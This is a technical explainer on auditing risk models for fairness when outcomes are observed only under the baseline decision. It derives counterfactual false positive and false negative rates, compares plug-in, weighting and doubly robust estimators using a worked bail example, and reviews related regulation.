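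Unconfoundedness and positivity pull against each other. Every covariate the auditor adds makes it easier to believe that nothing important is missing, but it also makes it more likely that some kinds of people never received the baseline decision. In the extreme case, the covariates predict the decision perfectly. That leaves no room for hidden information to have influenced the decision, but nobody who received the intervention has a counterpart with a recorded $Y^0$. (Economists often call the two assumptions "missing at random" and "overlap", as in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*.)

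### Deriving the formulas

The derivation for the cFPR follows Mishler and colleagues, with one of their steps split in two. It begins by rewriting the definition, which requires no assumptions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{cFPR} &= P(S=1 \mid Y^0=0, A=a) \\[4pt]
&= \frac{P(S=1,\; Y^0=0,\; A=a)}{P(Y^0=0,\; A=a)} \\[4pt]
&= \frac{E[\,S(1-Y^0)\,1\{A=a\}\,]}{E[\,(1-Y^0)\,1\{A=a\}\,]}
\end{aligned}$$

Here E is an average over the whole population, and 1{A=a} equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. The second line applies the definition of conditional probability. The third line holds because S and $Y^0$ are 0 or 1, so the product in the numerator equals 1 only for flagged members of the group who would have no adverse outcome.

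The next step replaces each person's $Y^0$ with the average $Y^0$ among people who have the same A, X and S. This doesn't change the overall average, a fact known as the law of iterated expectations. S and 1{A=a} can stay outside the inner average because they are the same for everyone in such a set:

$$E[\,S(1-Y^0)\,1\{A=a\}\,] = E\big[\,S\,(1-E[Y^0 \mid A,X,S])\,1\{A=a\}\,\big]$$

The denominator changes in the same way. The assumptions are needed only to rewrite the inner average:

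$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y^0 \mid A,X,S] &= E[Y^0 \mid A,X,S,D=0] && \text{(unconfoundedness, positivity)} \\
&= E[Y \mid A,X,S,D=0] && \text{(consistency)} \\
&= \mu_0(A,X,S)
\end{aligned}$$

Unconfoundedness makes it legitimate to look only at people who received the baseline decision, positivity guarantees that there are some, and consistency replaces their $Y^0$ with the recorded Y. The result, μ0, is the *outcome regression*: the share of people with those characteristics who had an adverse outcome after the baseline decision. It contains nothing counterfactual. Substituting it gives the first formula below, and the same steps with 1 − S in place of S and $Y^0$ in place of 1 − $Y^0$ give the second:

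$$\text{cFPR} = \frac{E[\,S(1-\mu_0)\,1\{A=a\}\,]}{E[\,(1-\mu_0)\,1\{A=a\}\,]}, \qquad \text{cFNR} = \frac{E[\,(1-S)\,\mu_0\,1\{A=a\}\,]}{E[\,\mu_0\,1\{A=a\}\,]}$$

The formulas split each person between the two columns of the error table. A defendant with μ0 = 0.3 counts as 0.7 of a person who would not offend and 0.3 of a person who would.

Wastvedt and colleagues, who work on clinical risk models, give an equivalent version that uses the propensity score instead of μ0:

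$$\text{cFPR} = \frac{E\!\left[\frac{(1-D)\,S\,(1-Y)\,1\{A=a\}}{1-\pi}\right]}{E\!\left[\frac{(1-D)(1-Y)\,1\{A=a\}}{1-\pi}\right]}, \qquad \text{cFNR} = \frac{E\!\left[\frac{(1-D)(1-S)\,Y\,1\{A=a\}}{1-\pi}\right]}{E\!\left[\frac{(1-D)\,Y\,1\{A=a\}}{1-\pi}\right]}$$

The factor 1 − D drops everyone who received the intervention. Each remaining person gets a weight of 1/(1 − π), so that they also represent similar people who received the intervention. For example, if a quarter of a group of similar defendants were released, each released defendant in that group counts four times. Without positivity, some weights would require dividing by zero.

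Wastvedt and colleagues let A combine several characteristics, such as race and sex. The formulas don't change, but positivity then has to hold within every combination, which is harder when some groups are small.

### The bail audit, corrected

In the earlier bail example, the model passed an audit based on released defendants, with a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups. The correction below assumes unconfoundedness given only group and flag, which means that detainees would have offended as often as released defendants in the same group with the same flag.

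| | Everyone | New offences among released (μ0) | Expected not to offend | Expected to offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, flagged | 480 | 90 of 180 (50.0%) | 240.0 | 240.0 |
| Group A, not flagged | 520 | 60 of 420 (14.3%) | 445.7 | 74.3 |
| Group B, flagged | 340 | 120 of 260 (46.2%) | 183.1 | 156.9 |
| Group B, not flagged | 660 | 80 of 640 (12.5%) | 577.5 | 82.5 |

In group A, 685.7 people would not offend if released, and the model flagged 240 of them, for a cFPR of 35.0%. It missed 74.3 of the 314.3 who would offend, for a cFNR of 23.6%. The same calculation for group B gives a cFPR of 24.1% and a cFNR of 34.5%. The model now fails the audit on both rates, with a cFPR about 11 percentage points higher for group A and a cFNR about 11 points higher for group B.

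The weights explain the change. Judges released only 180 of the 480 flagged defendants in group A, so each released defendant gets a weight of 2.67, and the 90 who did not offend stand for 240 people. In group B, where judges released most flagged defendants, the weight is only 1.31. The audit of released defendants had undercounted harmless flagged people in both groups, but far more in group A.

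### Which covariates belong in the audit?

The corrected rates are only as good as the assumption behind them, and group and flag are a very short list of covariates. Suppose the court's file also shows whether each defendant has a record of violence, and that judges paid attention to it. Among flagged defendants in group A, the numbers might be:

| | Released | Offended after release | Detained |
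|---|---|---|---|
| No violent record | 120 | 45 (37.5%) | 60 |
| Violent record | 60 | 45 (75.0%) | 240 |

The totals match the earlier example, with 180 released, 90 new offences and 300 detained. But most of the detainees have a violent record, and released defendants with such a record offended twice as often as those without one. Applying each rate to the matching detainees gives 202.5 expected offenders instead of 150. If nothing changes for unflagged defendants, group A's cFPR falls from 35.0% to 29.6% and its cFNR from 23.6% to 20.3%, so leaving out this covariate had overstated both error rates.

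The flag itself belongs on the list. If judges saw it, it influenced their decisions, and conditioning on it accounts for that influence. It may also reflect information that the auditor doesn't have, such as a defendant's answers in an interview. Mishler and colleagues add that unconfoundedness can be plausible even with few covariates if the flag largely drives the decisions or happens to predict $Y^0$ accurately.

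The second reason applies even if no judge saw the flag. The derivation moved S outside the inner average, which is valid only if S is the same for everyone in the set. An auditor who conditioned on group alone would assign everyone in group A the same risk, 150/600 or 25%. The formulas would then return a cFPR of 48% and a cFNR of 52%, which are the shares of the group that the model flagged and did not flag, respectively. The auditor can leave out the flag only if the other covariates determine it, as they do when they include all of the model's inputs.

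Covariates need to describe the person before the decision, because anything that happened afterward may be a result of it. A defendant's employment six months after arrest, for example, should be left out because it depends partly on whether the judge sent them to jail.

But an auditor may use variables that the model cannot. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) examines cases where the records contain everything needed for unconfoundedness, but the deployed model has access to only part of it. The paper gives three reasons for this. The information may not be ready in time. For example, a county may record a hotline call that its software can't analyze while the screener is deciding. The law or ethics may rule the information out, as with race. Or the institution may want a model simple enough to interpret, which excludes data such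 as notes from a student's meetings with an adviser.

The usual practice is to discard such variables altogether and train the model on people who received the relevant decision. Let V be the permitted variables and Z the excluded ones. The resulting error in the predicted risk, for people with V = v, is

$$b(v) = \int \mu_0(v,z)\,\big[\,p(z \mid V=v, D=0) - p(z \mid V=v)\,\big]\,dz$$

The term in brackets measures how the mix of excluded characteristics differs between people who received the baseline decision and everyone else with the same values of V. In the bail example, a third of the released flagged defendants in group A had a violent record, compared with 62.5% of all flagged defendants in the group. Ignoring the record therefore gives a risk of 50% instead of the correct 60.9%. Guessing the excluded variable from the permitted ones does not remove the error, because the guess adds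 no information.

The remedy is to estimate μ0 using both V and Z and then average over Z. A test on the Allegheny hotline data predicted which families would be offered services if the county investigated. It used race and the allegations in the call to fit the final model but excluded them from the model's inputs. The estimated mean squared error fell from 0.290 under the usual practice to about 0.25. A follow-up, *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding (2026)*, found in numerical experiments that its methods consistently beat one that ignored the excluded variables. It notes that the causal assumptions cannot be tested.

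For an audit, the formulas already include this averaging, because the final rates depend only on group and flag. A city could bar its bail model from using race or psychiatric history and still give both to the auditor. Mishler and colleagues point out that researchers need to collect such covariates only once, while a model's inputs must be available for every new case.

### People who never receive the baseline decision

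When positivity fails, μ0 is undefined for some people, so the formulas cannot be applied to them. Suppose, setting the violent record aside, that 100 of the 300 flagged detainees in group A faced murder charges that made them ineligible for release. No comparable defendant was released, so computing the cFPR of 35.0% meant extrapolating to these 100 from the offence rate among other flagged defendants.

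The most common response is *trimming*, which removes such people from the audit. In the example, trimming leaves 900 people in group A, of whom the model flagged 380. The cFPR becomes 190/635.7, or 29.9%, and the cFNR becomes 28.1%. These rates describe a different population, defendants who had some chance of release, so they aren't better estimates of the earlier rates. If trimming removes many people from one group and few from the other, it can also change the comparison between groups.

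Before building and correcting a model, Mishler and colleagues estimated the propensity score of each call in the Allegheny data and removed the calls with a score above 0.99, about 20% of the total. Their results did not change substantially when they kept those calls. In their paper on evaluating risk assessments, Coston and colleagues justify this kind of filtering by arguing that nobody needs a risk score when the decision is nearly certain.

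That argument works well when a statute dictates the decision, but it is weaker when the certainty comes from habit. If judges have always jailed homeless defendants who miss a court date, a new risk model might be introduced partly to change that practice, and a trimmed audit would leave out the people most affected. Auditors should at least report whom they removed and how many came from each group.

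The alternative is to keep everyone and let a statistical model extend μ0 to people unlike any who received the baseline decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* shows how this can fail undetected. The experiment used Allegheny hotline records from 2010 to 2014 and took foster placement as the outcome, which is observed only for investigated calls. The researchers altered the data so that screeners correctly rejected every call whose estimated chance of investigation was 90% or less. A model trained on the investigated calls did not generalize to the confidently rejected ones, and testing it on other investigated calls did not reveal the problem. In the unaltered data, the model did give the confidently rejected calls low risk scores, so extrapolation isn't always wrong, but no test on the investigated calls alone could have established whether it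 was.

### Filling the gaps with expert agreement

The same paper proposes a third option, based on the idea that experts may know what the outcome would be when they nearly always make the decision that hides it. The method estimates each person's chance of having a recorded outcome and, where that chance is below 5%, fills in the outcome that the experts' decision implies. For bail, this means assuming that defendants whom judges almost always detain would have offended if released. Weighting handles the remaining cases, which still requires unconfoundedness.

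De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) develop the idea further in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*. Usually only one expert sees each case, so agreement between experts can't be observed directly. If one screener handles all the night calls, a model might predict night-time decisions very confidently only because that screener is predictable. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore calculate how much each prediction would change if a given expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They treat a confident prediction as agreement only if it doesn't depend on one or a few experts.

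The estimates depend on the assumption that experts who agree are right, which, according to the 2018 paper, data on past decisions can't test. Experts can also agree because they share a prejudice or follow an exclusionary policy. This is a serious problem for the paper's own example of defendants who are ineligible for bail. Judges detain them because the law requires it, so their agreement is very little evidence of whether a particular defendant would have offended.

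In an audit, the rule also makes models that agree with past decisions look more accurate. If the auditor assumes that all 100 murder defendants would have offended, every flag on them counts as correct. Group A's cFPR is then 29.9% and its cFNR is 20.4%, the lowest values that any assumption about those 100 people can give. If none of them would have offended, the rates would be 39.4% and 28.1%.

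The danger is greatest when past decisions were discriminatory. For example, judges might have detained nearly every flagged defendant in group A who had no fixed address, but released 40% of such defendants in group B. The rule would label all the group A detainees as offenders, so the audit would count no false positives among them. In group B, flagged defendants who were released and did not offend would still count as false positives. The model would therefore appear to perform better on group A the more uniformly judges had mistreated that group.

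De-Arteaga and colleagues note that with a 5% threshold, the rule can copy a bias the experts share only if they make the same decision about some subgroup at least 95% of the time. If judges detained 80% of one group and 50% of another, the rule would fill in nothing. They also suggest checking whether the resulting model flags some groups more often than others, but say that no diagnostic can establish whether the experts' agreement reflects bias. Reporting an audit's rates both with and without the filled-in labels seems safer than relying on either alone.

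### Outcomes that exist only after an investigation

All of these methods assume that people who received the baseline decision have a recorded outcome. This assumption fails if a child-welfare audit uses placement in foster care as the adverse outcome and no investigation as the baseline, because no call with D = 0 has a placement outcome. Even if positivity holds, so that every kind of call has some chance of going uninvestigated, there are no data from which to estimate μ0, and adding covariates or calls would not provide them.

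If an auditor enters "not placed" for the uninvestigated calls, μ0 is zero for everyone, the cFPR equals the share of the group that the model flags, and the cFNR is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. The entry is literally correct, since no child would enter foster care without an investigation, but it does not measure the danger to a child whose family the county leaves alone.

Under the corresponding assumptions about $Y^1$, investigated calls identify the chance of placement if the county investigates. An agency may have good reasons to want that number, but it differs from the risk if the county does nothing. A child could be in serious danger at home and still have a low chance of placement, because the county can offer the family other help once it investigates.

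Fraud audits avoid this problem because an investigation doesn't change whether a tax return is fraudulent. $Y^0$ and $Y^1$ are therefore the same, and the investigated returns can supply the labels. Valdrighi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between labels that exist for everyone but are hidden and labels that exist only if a particular decision is made. Loan default, like foster placement, can occur only after a particular decision, but for loans that decision is approval, which is also the baseline. Before applying any of the formulas, an auditor needs to check that the chosen outcome can be observed under the baseline decision.

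## How are the rates estimated, and how precise are the estimates?

The formulas for cFPR and cFNR depend on the outcome regression μ0 and the propensity score π. In the bail example, an auditor could calculate both from a table of counts because defendants differed only in group and flag. Real data describe people in far more detail, and few people match exactly, so the auditor has to estimate μ0 and π with statistical models. A hat marks an estimate, so $\hat\mu_0$ is a fitted model's estimate of a person's risk under the baseline decision.

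### Estimators that need only one model

For the *plug-in* estimator, the auditor fits the outcome regression to people who received the baseline decision, uses it to predict $Y^0$ for everyone, and substitutes the predictions for μ0 in the formulas. No later step corrects the regression's mistakes, so if it underestimates how often detained defendants would offend if released, the audit counts too many of them as harmless.

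In *inverse-probability weighting*, the auditor fits a model of the past decisions to estimate each person's propensity score $\hat\pi$, keeps only people who received the baseline decision, and weights each one by $1/(1-\hat\pi)$. Wastvedt and colleagues chose this method for clinical risk models, arguing that doctors base treatment on well-known combinations of variables, whereas the biology behind an outcome is much harder to model. The method fails if the propensity model is misspecified, and in their simulations this biased the estimated error rates.

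The two methods give the same answers in the bail example, where both models reproduce the frequencies in each cell of a table. Their answers differ when the models have to generalize across people who are similar but not identical.

### The doubly robust estimator

A *doubly robust* estimator uses both models. Mishler and colleagues build theirs from a pseudo-outcome, a number that stands in for each person's $Y^0$:

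$$\phi = \frac{(1-D)(Y-\mu_0)}{1-\pi} + \mu_0$$

The formula starts with each person's predicted risk, μ0. For people who received the baseline decision, it adds the prediction error, Y − μ0, multiplied by the weight. The table applies the formula to three defendants.

| Defendant | π | μ0 | Calculation | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, offended | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7/0.4 + 0.3 | 2.05 |
| Released, did not offend | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3/0.4 + 0.3 | −0.45 |
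| Detained | any | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 | 0.5 |

Values such as 2.05 and −0.45 cannot be probabilities, but they average out correctly. Among 100 defendants with π = 0.6 and μ0 = 0.3, the 60 detainees contribute 0.3 each, or 18 in total. Of the 40 released, the 12 who offend contribute 2.05 each, or 24.6 in total, and the 28 who do not contribute −0.45 each, or −12.6 in total. The sum is 30, the number who would offend if all 100 were released.

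The estimated rates are ratios of sums over the members of group a:

$$\widehat{\text{cFPR}} = \frac{\sum S_i(1-\hat\phi_i)}{\sum (1-\hat\phi_i)}, \qquad \widehat{\text{cFNR}} = \frac{\sum (1-S_i)\hat\phi_i}{\sum \hat\phi_i}$$

In a small group, the averaging can produce an impossible error rate. If a group's only flagged members were the first and last defendants in the table, their values of 1 − φ would be −1.05 and 0.5, and the estimated cFPR would normally be negative. Wastvedt and colleagues note this drawback of the estimator and also describe a doubly robust version that stays between 0 and 1. That version fits the outcome model with the propensity weights so that the correction terms sum to zero. Weighting can't produce a negative estimate, because its denominator is a sum of nonnegative terms and its numerator is the sum of some of those terms.

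### Why the errors multiply

For people with given characteristics, the average error in the estimated pseudo-outcome is

$$\frac{(\mu_0-\hat\mu_0)(\hat\pi-\pi)}{1-\hat\pi}$$

The numerator is one model's error times the other's, so it vanishes if either model is right. Suppose the truth is μ0 = 0.3 and π = 0.6, and compare what the three methods estimate for the average $Y^0$:

| Fitted μ0 | Fitted π | Plug-in | Weighting | Doubly robust |
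|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The doubly robust estimate is closest here even though both models are wrong. That isn't guaranteed, because the formula divides by $1-\hat\pi$, which magnifies the errors for people who almost never receive the baseline decision.

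The product also matters when both models are roughly right and improve with more data. The error of a simple average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of people, so a hundred times as many people makes it ten times smaller. Flexible machine-learning models usually improve more slowly. If each model's error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, the same increase makes it only about three times smaller, and a plug-in estimate can improve just as slowly. But the product of the two errors becomes ten times smaller. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) derives the same structure for an estimator of demographic parity, in which models of the group and the outcome compensate for each other.

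A doubly robust estimate approaches the right value as the data grow if at least one of its two models is correct. One correct model is not enough for the usual confidence intervals, which require both models to approach the truth quickly enough for the product of their errors to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. If judges acted on information missing from the file, the estimate can be wrong however well both models fit the data.

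A flexible model can nearly reproduce the outcomes it was fitted to. For those people, Y − $\hat\mu_0$ would be close to zero, which would remove the correction the method depends on. *Cross-fitting* prevents this. The auditor divides the file into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them, and computes φ for people in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives everyone a pseudo-outcome from models fitted without their record.

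### Confidence intervals for the rates and the gap

An *influence function* measures how much each person's record moves an estimate. For the cFPR and cFNR of group a, the influence functions are

$$g_a = \frac{1\{A=a\}(1-\phi)(S-\text{cFPR})}{E[1\{A=a\}(1-\phi)]}, \qquad h_a = \frac{1\{A=a\}\,\phi\,(1-S-\text{cFNR})}{E[1\{A=a\}\,\phi]}$$

The auditor computes the value for every person in the file, takes the standard deviation, and divides by $\sqrt{n}$ to get a standard error. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. For the gap in cFPR between two groups, the auditor does the same with $g_0 - g_1$. (The extended version of Mishler and colleagues' paper misprints two of these formulas. It has S where $h_a$ needs 1 − S, and its interval uses the variance where it needs the standard deviation.)

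Applied to the bail example, with 1,000 defendants per group and only group and flag as covariates, the method gives:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cFPR | 35.0% (30.6 to 39.4) | 24.1% (20.9 to 27.3) | 10.9 points (5.4 to 16.4) |
| cFNR | 23.6% (18.2 to 29.1) | 34.5% (28.2 to 40.7) | −10.8 points (−19.1 to −2.5) |

The intervals for the cFNR are wider because fewer defendants would offend than would not. Missing outcomes also reduce precision. If the court knew what all 1,000 defendants in group A would have done, the margin of error on the group's cFPR would be about 3.6 points instead of 4.4.

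These margins reflect chance variation only. If unconfoundedness fails, the true rate can lie well outside the interval, however many cases the auditor collects.

### How the estimators perform in simulations

Mishler and colleagues tested the theory on simulated people whose true risks they knew. They ran each procedure 500 times at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 20,000 and took the true values from a separate sample of 500,000. To imitate models that learn slowly, they added noise to the true μ0 and π and made it shrink slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the sample size $n$ grew. They then used the estimated rates to adjust a risk model for fairness. The adjusted model's accuracy and fairness approached their targets at the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate with doubly robust estimates and more slowly with plug-in estimates.

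A further experiment estimated the error-rate gaps of one fixed model. Multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, the errors of the doubly robust estimates stayed level as the samples grew, while those of the plug-in estimates began to grow for the cFNR gap. This is good evidence that the theory holds when its conditions are met. But the simulations added noise to a known function, which is a much easier test than fitting a model to court records, so they don't show how large the errors would be in practice.

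The results for confidence intervals are less reassuring. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of runs. The actual percentages were:

| Sample size | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cFPR, group 0 | 99 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| cFPR, group 1 | 90 | 95 | 96 | 57 |
| cFNR, group 0 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 93 |
| cFNR, group 1 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 71 |
| Gap in cFPR | 98 | 99 | 97 | 92 |
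| Gap in cFNR | 99 | 99 | 94 | 94 |

Mishler and colleagues note that the median coverage across all their quantities and sample sizes was 95%. They attribute the shortfalls to the guarantee holding only as samples become large. That explanation doesn't fit the 57% and 71%, which occurred in the largest samples, where the guarantee should work best. A small bias that shrinks more slowly than the interval would produce this pattern, but they did not investigate the cause. Coverage was much better for the gaps, which matter most to a fairness audit.

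Other simulations are more favorable to the simpler methods. Wastvedt and colleagues found that a plug-in estimator with the correct outcome model did slightly better than weighting in small samples. Coston and colleagues found that doubly robust evaluation came closer to the truth than using recorded outcomes or complete cases, but both the outcome and propensity models in that experiment had the correct form, so plug-in or weighting would have worked as well. Coston and colleagues recommend the doubly robust method because an auditor with real data can't know which model is correct.

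### When almost nobody received the baseline decision

Positivity requires only that every kind of person had some chance of the baseline decision, but a very small chance can make the estimates unreliable. When π = 0.99, judges release one defendant in a hundred on average, and that person's outcome has to stand in for the outcomes of the other 99. With μ0 = 0.3, φ for the released defendant is about 70 if they offend and about −30 if they do not. Among 100 such defendants, there is a 37% chance that judges release none at all. The weighting estimator then has no observed outcomes for this group, and the doubly robust estimator relies entirely on the outcome model's predictions for them.

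For people with given characteristics, the variance of φ is

$$\frac{\mu_0(1-\mu_0)}{1-\pi}$$

Compared with knowing every outcome, the denominator multiplies the variance by 2 at π = 0.5, by 10 at π = 0.9 and by 100 at π = 0.99. If judges detained one group more readily than another, the estimates of that group's error rates will therefore tend to be less precise, even if the file contains the same number of people from each group.

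A common remedy is to *truncate* the propensity score, replacing any estimate above a cap with the cap. Unlike trimming, this keeps everyone in the audit. With a cap of 0.95, the largest possible weight is 20 instead of 100. For defendants whose true propensity is 0.99, the cap cuts the variance from their outcomes by a factor of 25 if the outcome model is right.

Truncation introduces bias. The weighting estimator now counts these defendants at a fifth of their actual number, so its rates give too much weight to people whom judges released more often. The doubly robust estimator counts them in full but retains 80% of the outcome model's error. If their true risk is 0.6 and the model predicts 0.4, the average φ is 0.44. Truncation thus makes the doubly robust estimator close to a plug-in estimator for the people about whom the data contain the least information.

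A cap does no such damage if no true propensity exceeds it. For example, Mishler and colleagues simulated data in which π never exceeded 0.975 and truncated their estimates at the same value. With real decisions, the largest true propensity is unknown, so it makes sense to try several caps. If the gap between groups changes substantially from one cap to another, the result depends on how the outcome model extrapolates.

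### Small and intersecting groups

Even with good overlap, some groups are too small for the standard estimators. Suppose a group has 60 patients, half received the baseline decision, and 20% of those had the adverse outcome. The weighted cFNR is then calculated from only six people, and with equal weights, changing the model's classification of one person changes the estimate by 17 percentage points. Crossing race with sex and age produces many groups of this size. Merging them into an "other" category gives a more stable estimate, but it can combine people for whom the model performs very differently.

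Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, start from the error rate of the whole population, which is easier to estimate, and adjust it for the group:

$$\text{cFPR}_a = \text{cFPR}_{\text{all}} \times \frac{P(A=a \mid Y^0=0, S=1)}{P(A=a \mid Y^0=0)}$$

In the bail example, the overall cFPR is 29.3%. Group A makes up 56.7% of the flagged defendants who would not offend but only 47.4% of all defendants who would not offend. Multiplying 29.3% by 56.7/47.4 gives a cFPR of 35.0% for group A, as before.

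Rewriting the rate helps only with an extra assumption, that people with the same covariates have the same risk whatever their group ($Y^0 \perp A \mid X$). The auditor can then use everyone who received the baseline decision to learn how covariates relate to risk, and use the covariates to estimate each person's chance of belonging to the group. Estimating group membership requires neither outcomes nor flags, so a hospital can also use records of patients whom the model never scored. The method combines estimates from the audit file and these outside records, giving the outside records the share α that produces the best predictions of group membership.

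The simulations used four groups, formed by two characteristics, and audit files of 100 to 2,000 people, and repeated each setting 500 times. At a sample size of 200, the older weighted estimator failed in at least one run for every group because there were too few people to compute it. For the smaller groups, it also failed at larger sample sizes. The new estimators always produced an estimate, and their results varied noticeably less. An outside file of 10,000 people added little. It reduced bias only slightly, and only when group membership was hard to predict. Its share α fell, as it should, when the two populations became less alike.

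The method always returns an estimate, but the estimate can be too imprecise to be useful. When Wastvedt and colleagues applied it to a hospital's COVID-19 model, the interval for the smallest group ran from 0 to 1. The extra assumption is also hard to justify in a fairness audit, since a model might fail a group because its members face risks that the covariates don't capture. In the paper's simulations, the estimators were robust to violations of the assumption, but an auditor should still have a reason to believe it holds in the case at hand.

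To summarize an audit of many intersecting groups, Wastvedt and colleagues take the average and the maximum of the absolute gaps between all pairs of groups. Because absolute gaps can't cancel out, chance alone makes a fair model look somewhat unfair. In their simulations, every estimator exaggerated low levels of unfairness in small samples. The ordinary bootstrap, which re-estimates a quantity on many random resamples of the data, is also unreliable when the true gaps are near zero, so the researchers use smaller resamples and rescale the results.

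The next step is to shuffle the group labels many times. The *u-value* is the share of shuffles in which the unfairness measured with the real labels exceeds the shuffled value by more than a chosen tolerance. A low u-value is evidence that the unfairness is within tolerance, so a model doesn't pass merely because the sample was too small to reveal a problem.

*FairLogue* (2026), a toolkit for auditing clinical models, translates this framework from R into Python. The error rates in the original framework concern a different treatment decision for the same patient, and shuffled labels are used only as a benchmark for the u-value. FairLogue's documentation instead describes the results as showing what would happen if patients were randomly assigned different identities.

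Sometimes the auditor doesn't know in advance which groups to examine. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes an "unfairness tree" that searches for them. The algorithm compares doubly robust estimates of $Y^0$ with the model's risk scores and splits the sample on the covariate along which they differ most. It then repeats the search within each part, stopping when a permutation test finds no significant difference. In simulations with 1,000 people, it reported a difference in 4.8% of runs when there was none, close to the intended 5%, and in 94% of runs when the scores were badly miscalibrated for some groups. It identified the variables responsible for the miscalibration 92% of the time when the miscalibration was large, but only 6% of the time when it was small.

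Those simulations concern calibration, meaning whether predicted risks match actual frequencies. The tree can search for differences in error rates instead, but Neher and Wolfson haven't tested its reliability for that, and they note that using a threshold reduces the effective sample size. In data from a heart-attack trial, they found that requiring at least 50 people in each final group gave reasonably stable results. They describe the estimated differences as exploratory because they used the same data to select the groups and measure the gaps. An auditor who finds a suspicious group this way should estimate its cFPR and cFNR on fresh data.

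### Using outcomes recorded after the intervention

The pseudo-outcome φ does not use the outcomes of people who received an intervention, such as whether tutored students passed. Chen and colleagues use these outcomes when the intervention was assigned at random in a trial. The simplest valid way to evaluate a model in a trial uses only the untreated group, which may be small.

*Nuisance parameter weighting* makes two estimates from the treated group. One weights treated people by their predicted risk without the intervention, much like a plug-in estimate. The other starts from their recorded outcomes and subtracts the estimated effect of the intervention. For example, if tutoring lowers a student's chance of failing by 0.3, a tutored student who failed counts as 1.3 failures without tutoring, and one who passed counts as 0.3. The method averages the two estimates and combines the result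 with the estimate from the untreated group.

Chen and colleagues designed their method for AUROC, though they say it extends to other measures of yes-or-no predictions. In their synthetic and real-data experiments, it picked the better of the candidate models more reliably than evaluation on the untreated group alone. They don't report an advantage over a doubly robust estimator, and there may be none in large samples. Mishler and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, no estimator of the cFPR or cFNR has a smaller variance than the doubly robust one as the sample grows. Any benefit would have to come from small samples or further assumptions about the intervention's effect.

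### Carrying out the audit

An auditor using the doubly robust method would proceed as follows:

1. Write down the baseline decision, the adverse outcome, the groups and the largest acceptable gap before calculating any rates. Confirm that records can show the outcome for people who received the baseline decision.
2. Collect each person's group, flag, past decision and recorded outcome, along with covariates that predate the decision. Ask the staff who made the decisions what information they used, and look for it in the file.
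3. Divide the file into five parts, keeping related people such as siblings together. Fit models for π and μ0 on four parts and predict for the fifth, until everyone has both predictions.
4. Check the propensity scores separately for each group. Count how many people received the baseline decision in every combination of group, flag and outcome, since a cell with only a handful of people can't support a precise rate. Decide whether to trim or truncate, and record how many members of each group this affects.
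5. Compute φ for each person, then the cFPR and cFNR for each group, the two gaps, and their confidence intervals.
6. Compare each interval with the tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 points, the bail model fails on cFPR, because the whole interval from 5.4 to 16.4 is above it. The cFNR result is inconclusive, since the gap could be anywhere from 2.5 to 19.1 points. An interval that contains zero doesn't establish that the groups have equal rates unless it also lies entirely within the tolerance.
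7. Repeat the calculation with the plug-in and weighting estimators and with different caps on the propensity score. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, look for a poorly fitting model or a group with little overlap before reporting any of them.
8. Publish the observed and complete-case rates next to the corrected ones, with the assumptions behind each, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on the correction.

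## What do real audits compute, and what changes when counterfactual rates are used?

Few laws prescribe a calculation for a fairness audit. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or screens job applicants, is an exception, and its calculation uses no outcomes at all. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor works out what share of each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two the tool selects, and divides each share by the highest one. With S = 0 for applicants whom the tool lets through, the *impact ratio* for group a is

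$$\text{impact ratio}_a = \frac{P(S=0 \mid A=a)}{\max_{a'} P(S=0 \mid A=a')}$$

For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no passing mark, but auditors often compare the ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths" threshold from US employment guidelines. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this threshold to two standard research datasets. A classifier built on the COMPAS data had a ratio of 0.645 by race, and one built on the Adult census data had a ratio of 0.078 by sex. (The "counterfactual" in that title doesn't refer to $Y^0$.)

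Missing outcomes can't distort an impact ratio. Valdrighi and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their study of selective labels because an auditor can estimate it directly even when outcomes are missing. In the invented bail example, the model left 52% of group A and 66% of group B unflagged. The impact ratio is therefore 0.79 regardless of what the detainees would have done if released, but the cFPR depends heavily on it.

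But the ratio measures only how often the tool rejects people, not how often it rejects them wrongly. An employer that wanted to know how many capable applicants its software rejects would have the same problem as D'Amour's loan company, because it has job performance records only for the people it hired.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act regulates accuracy but leaves the choice of measure to the provider. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must declare the metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how the system performs for particular groups. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The Act doesn't specify an error rate, and it leaves open whether accuracy means agreement with the recorded outcome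 or with the outcome under a baseline decision.

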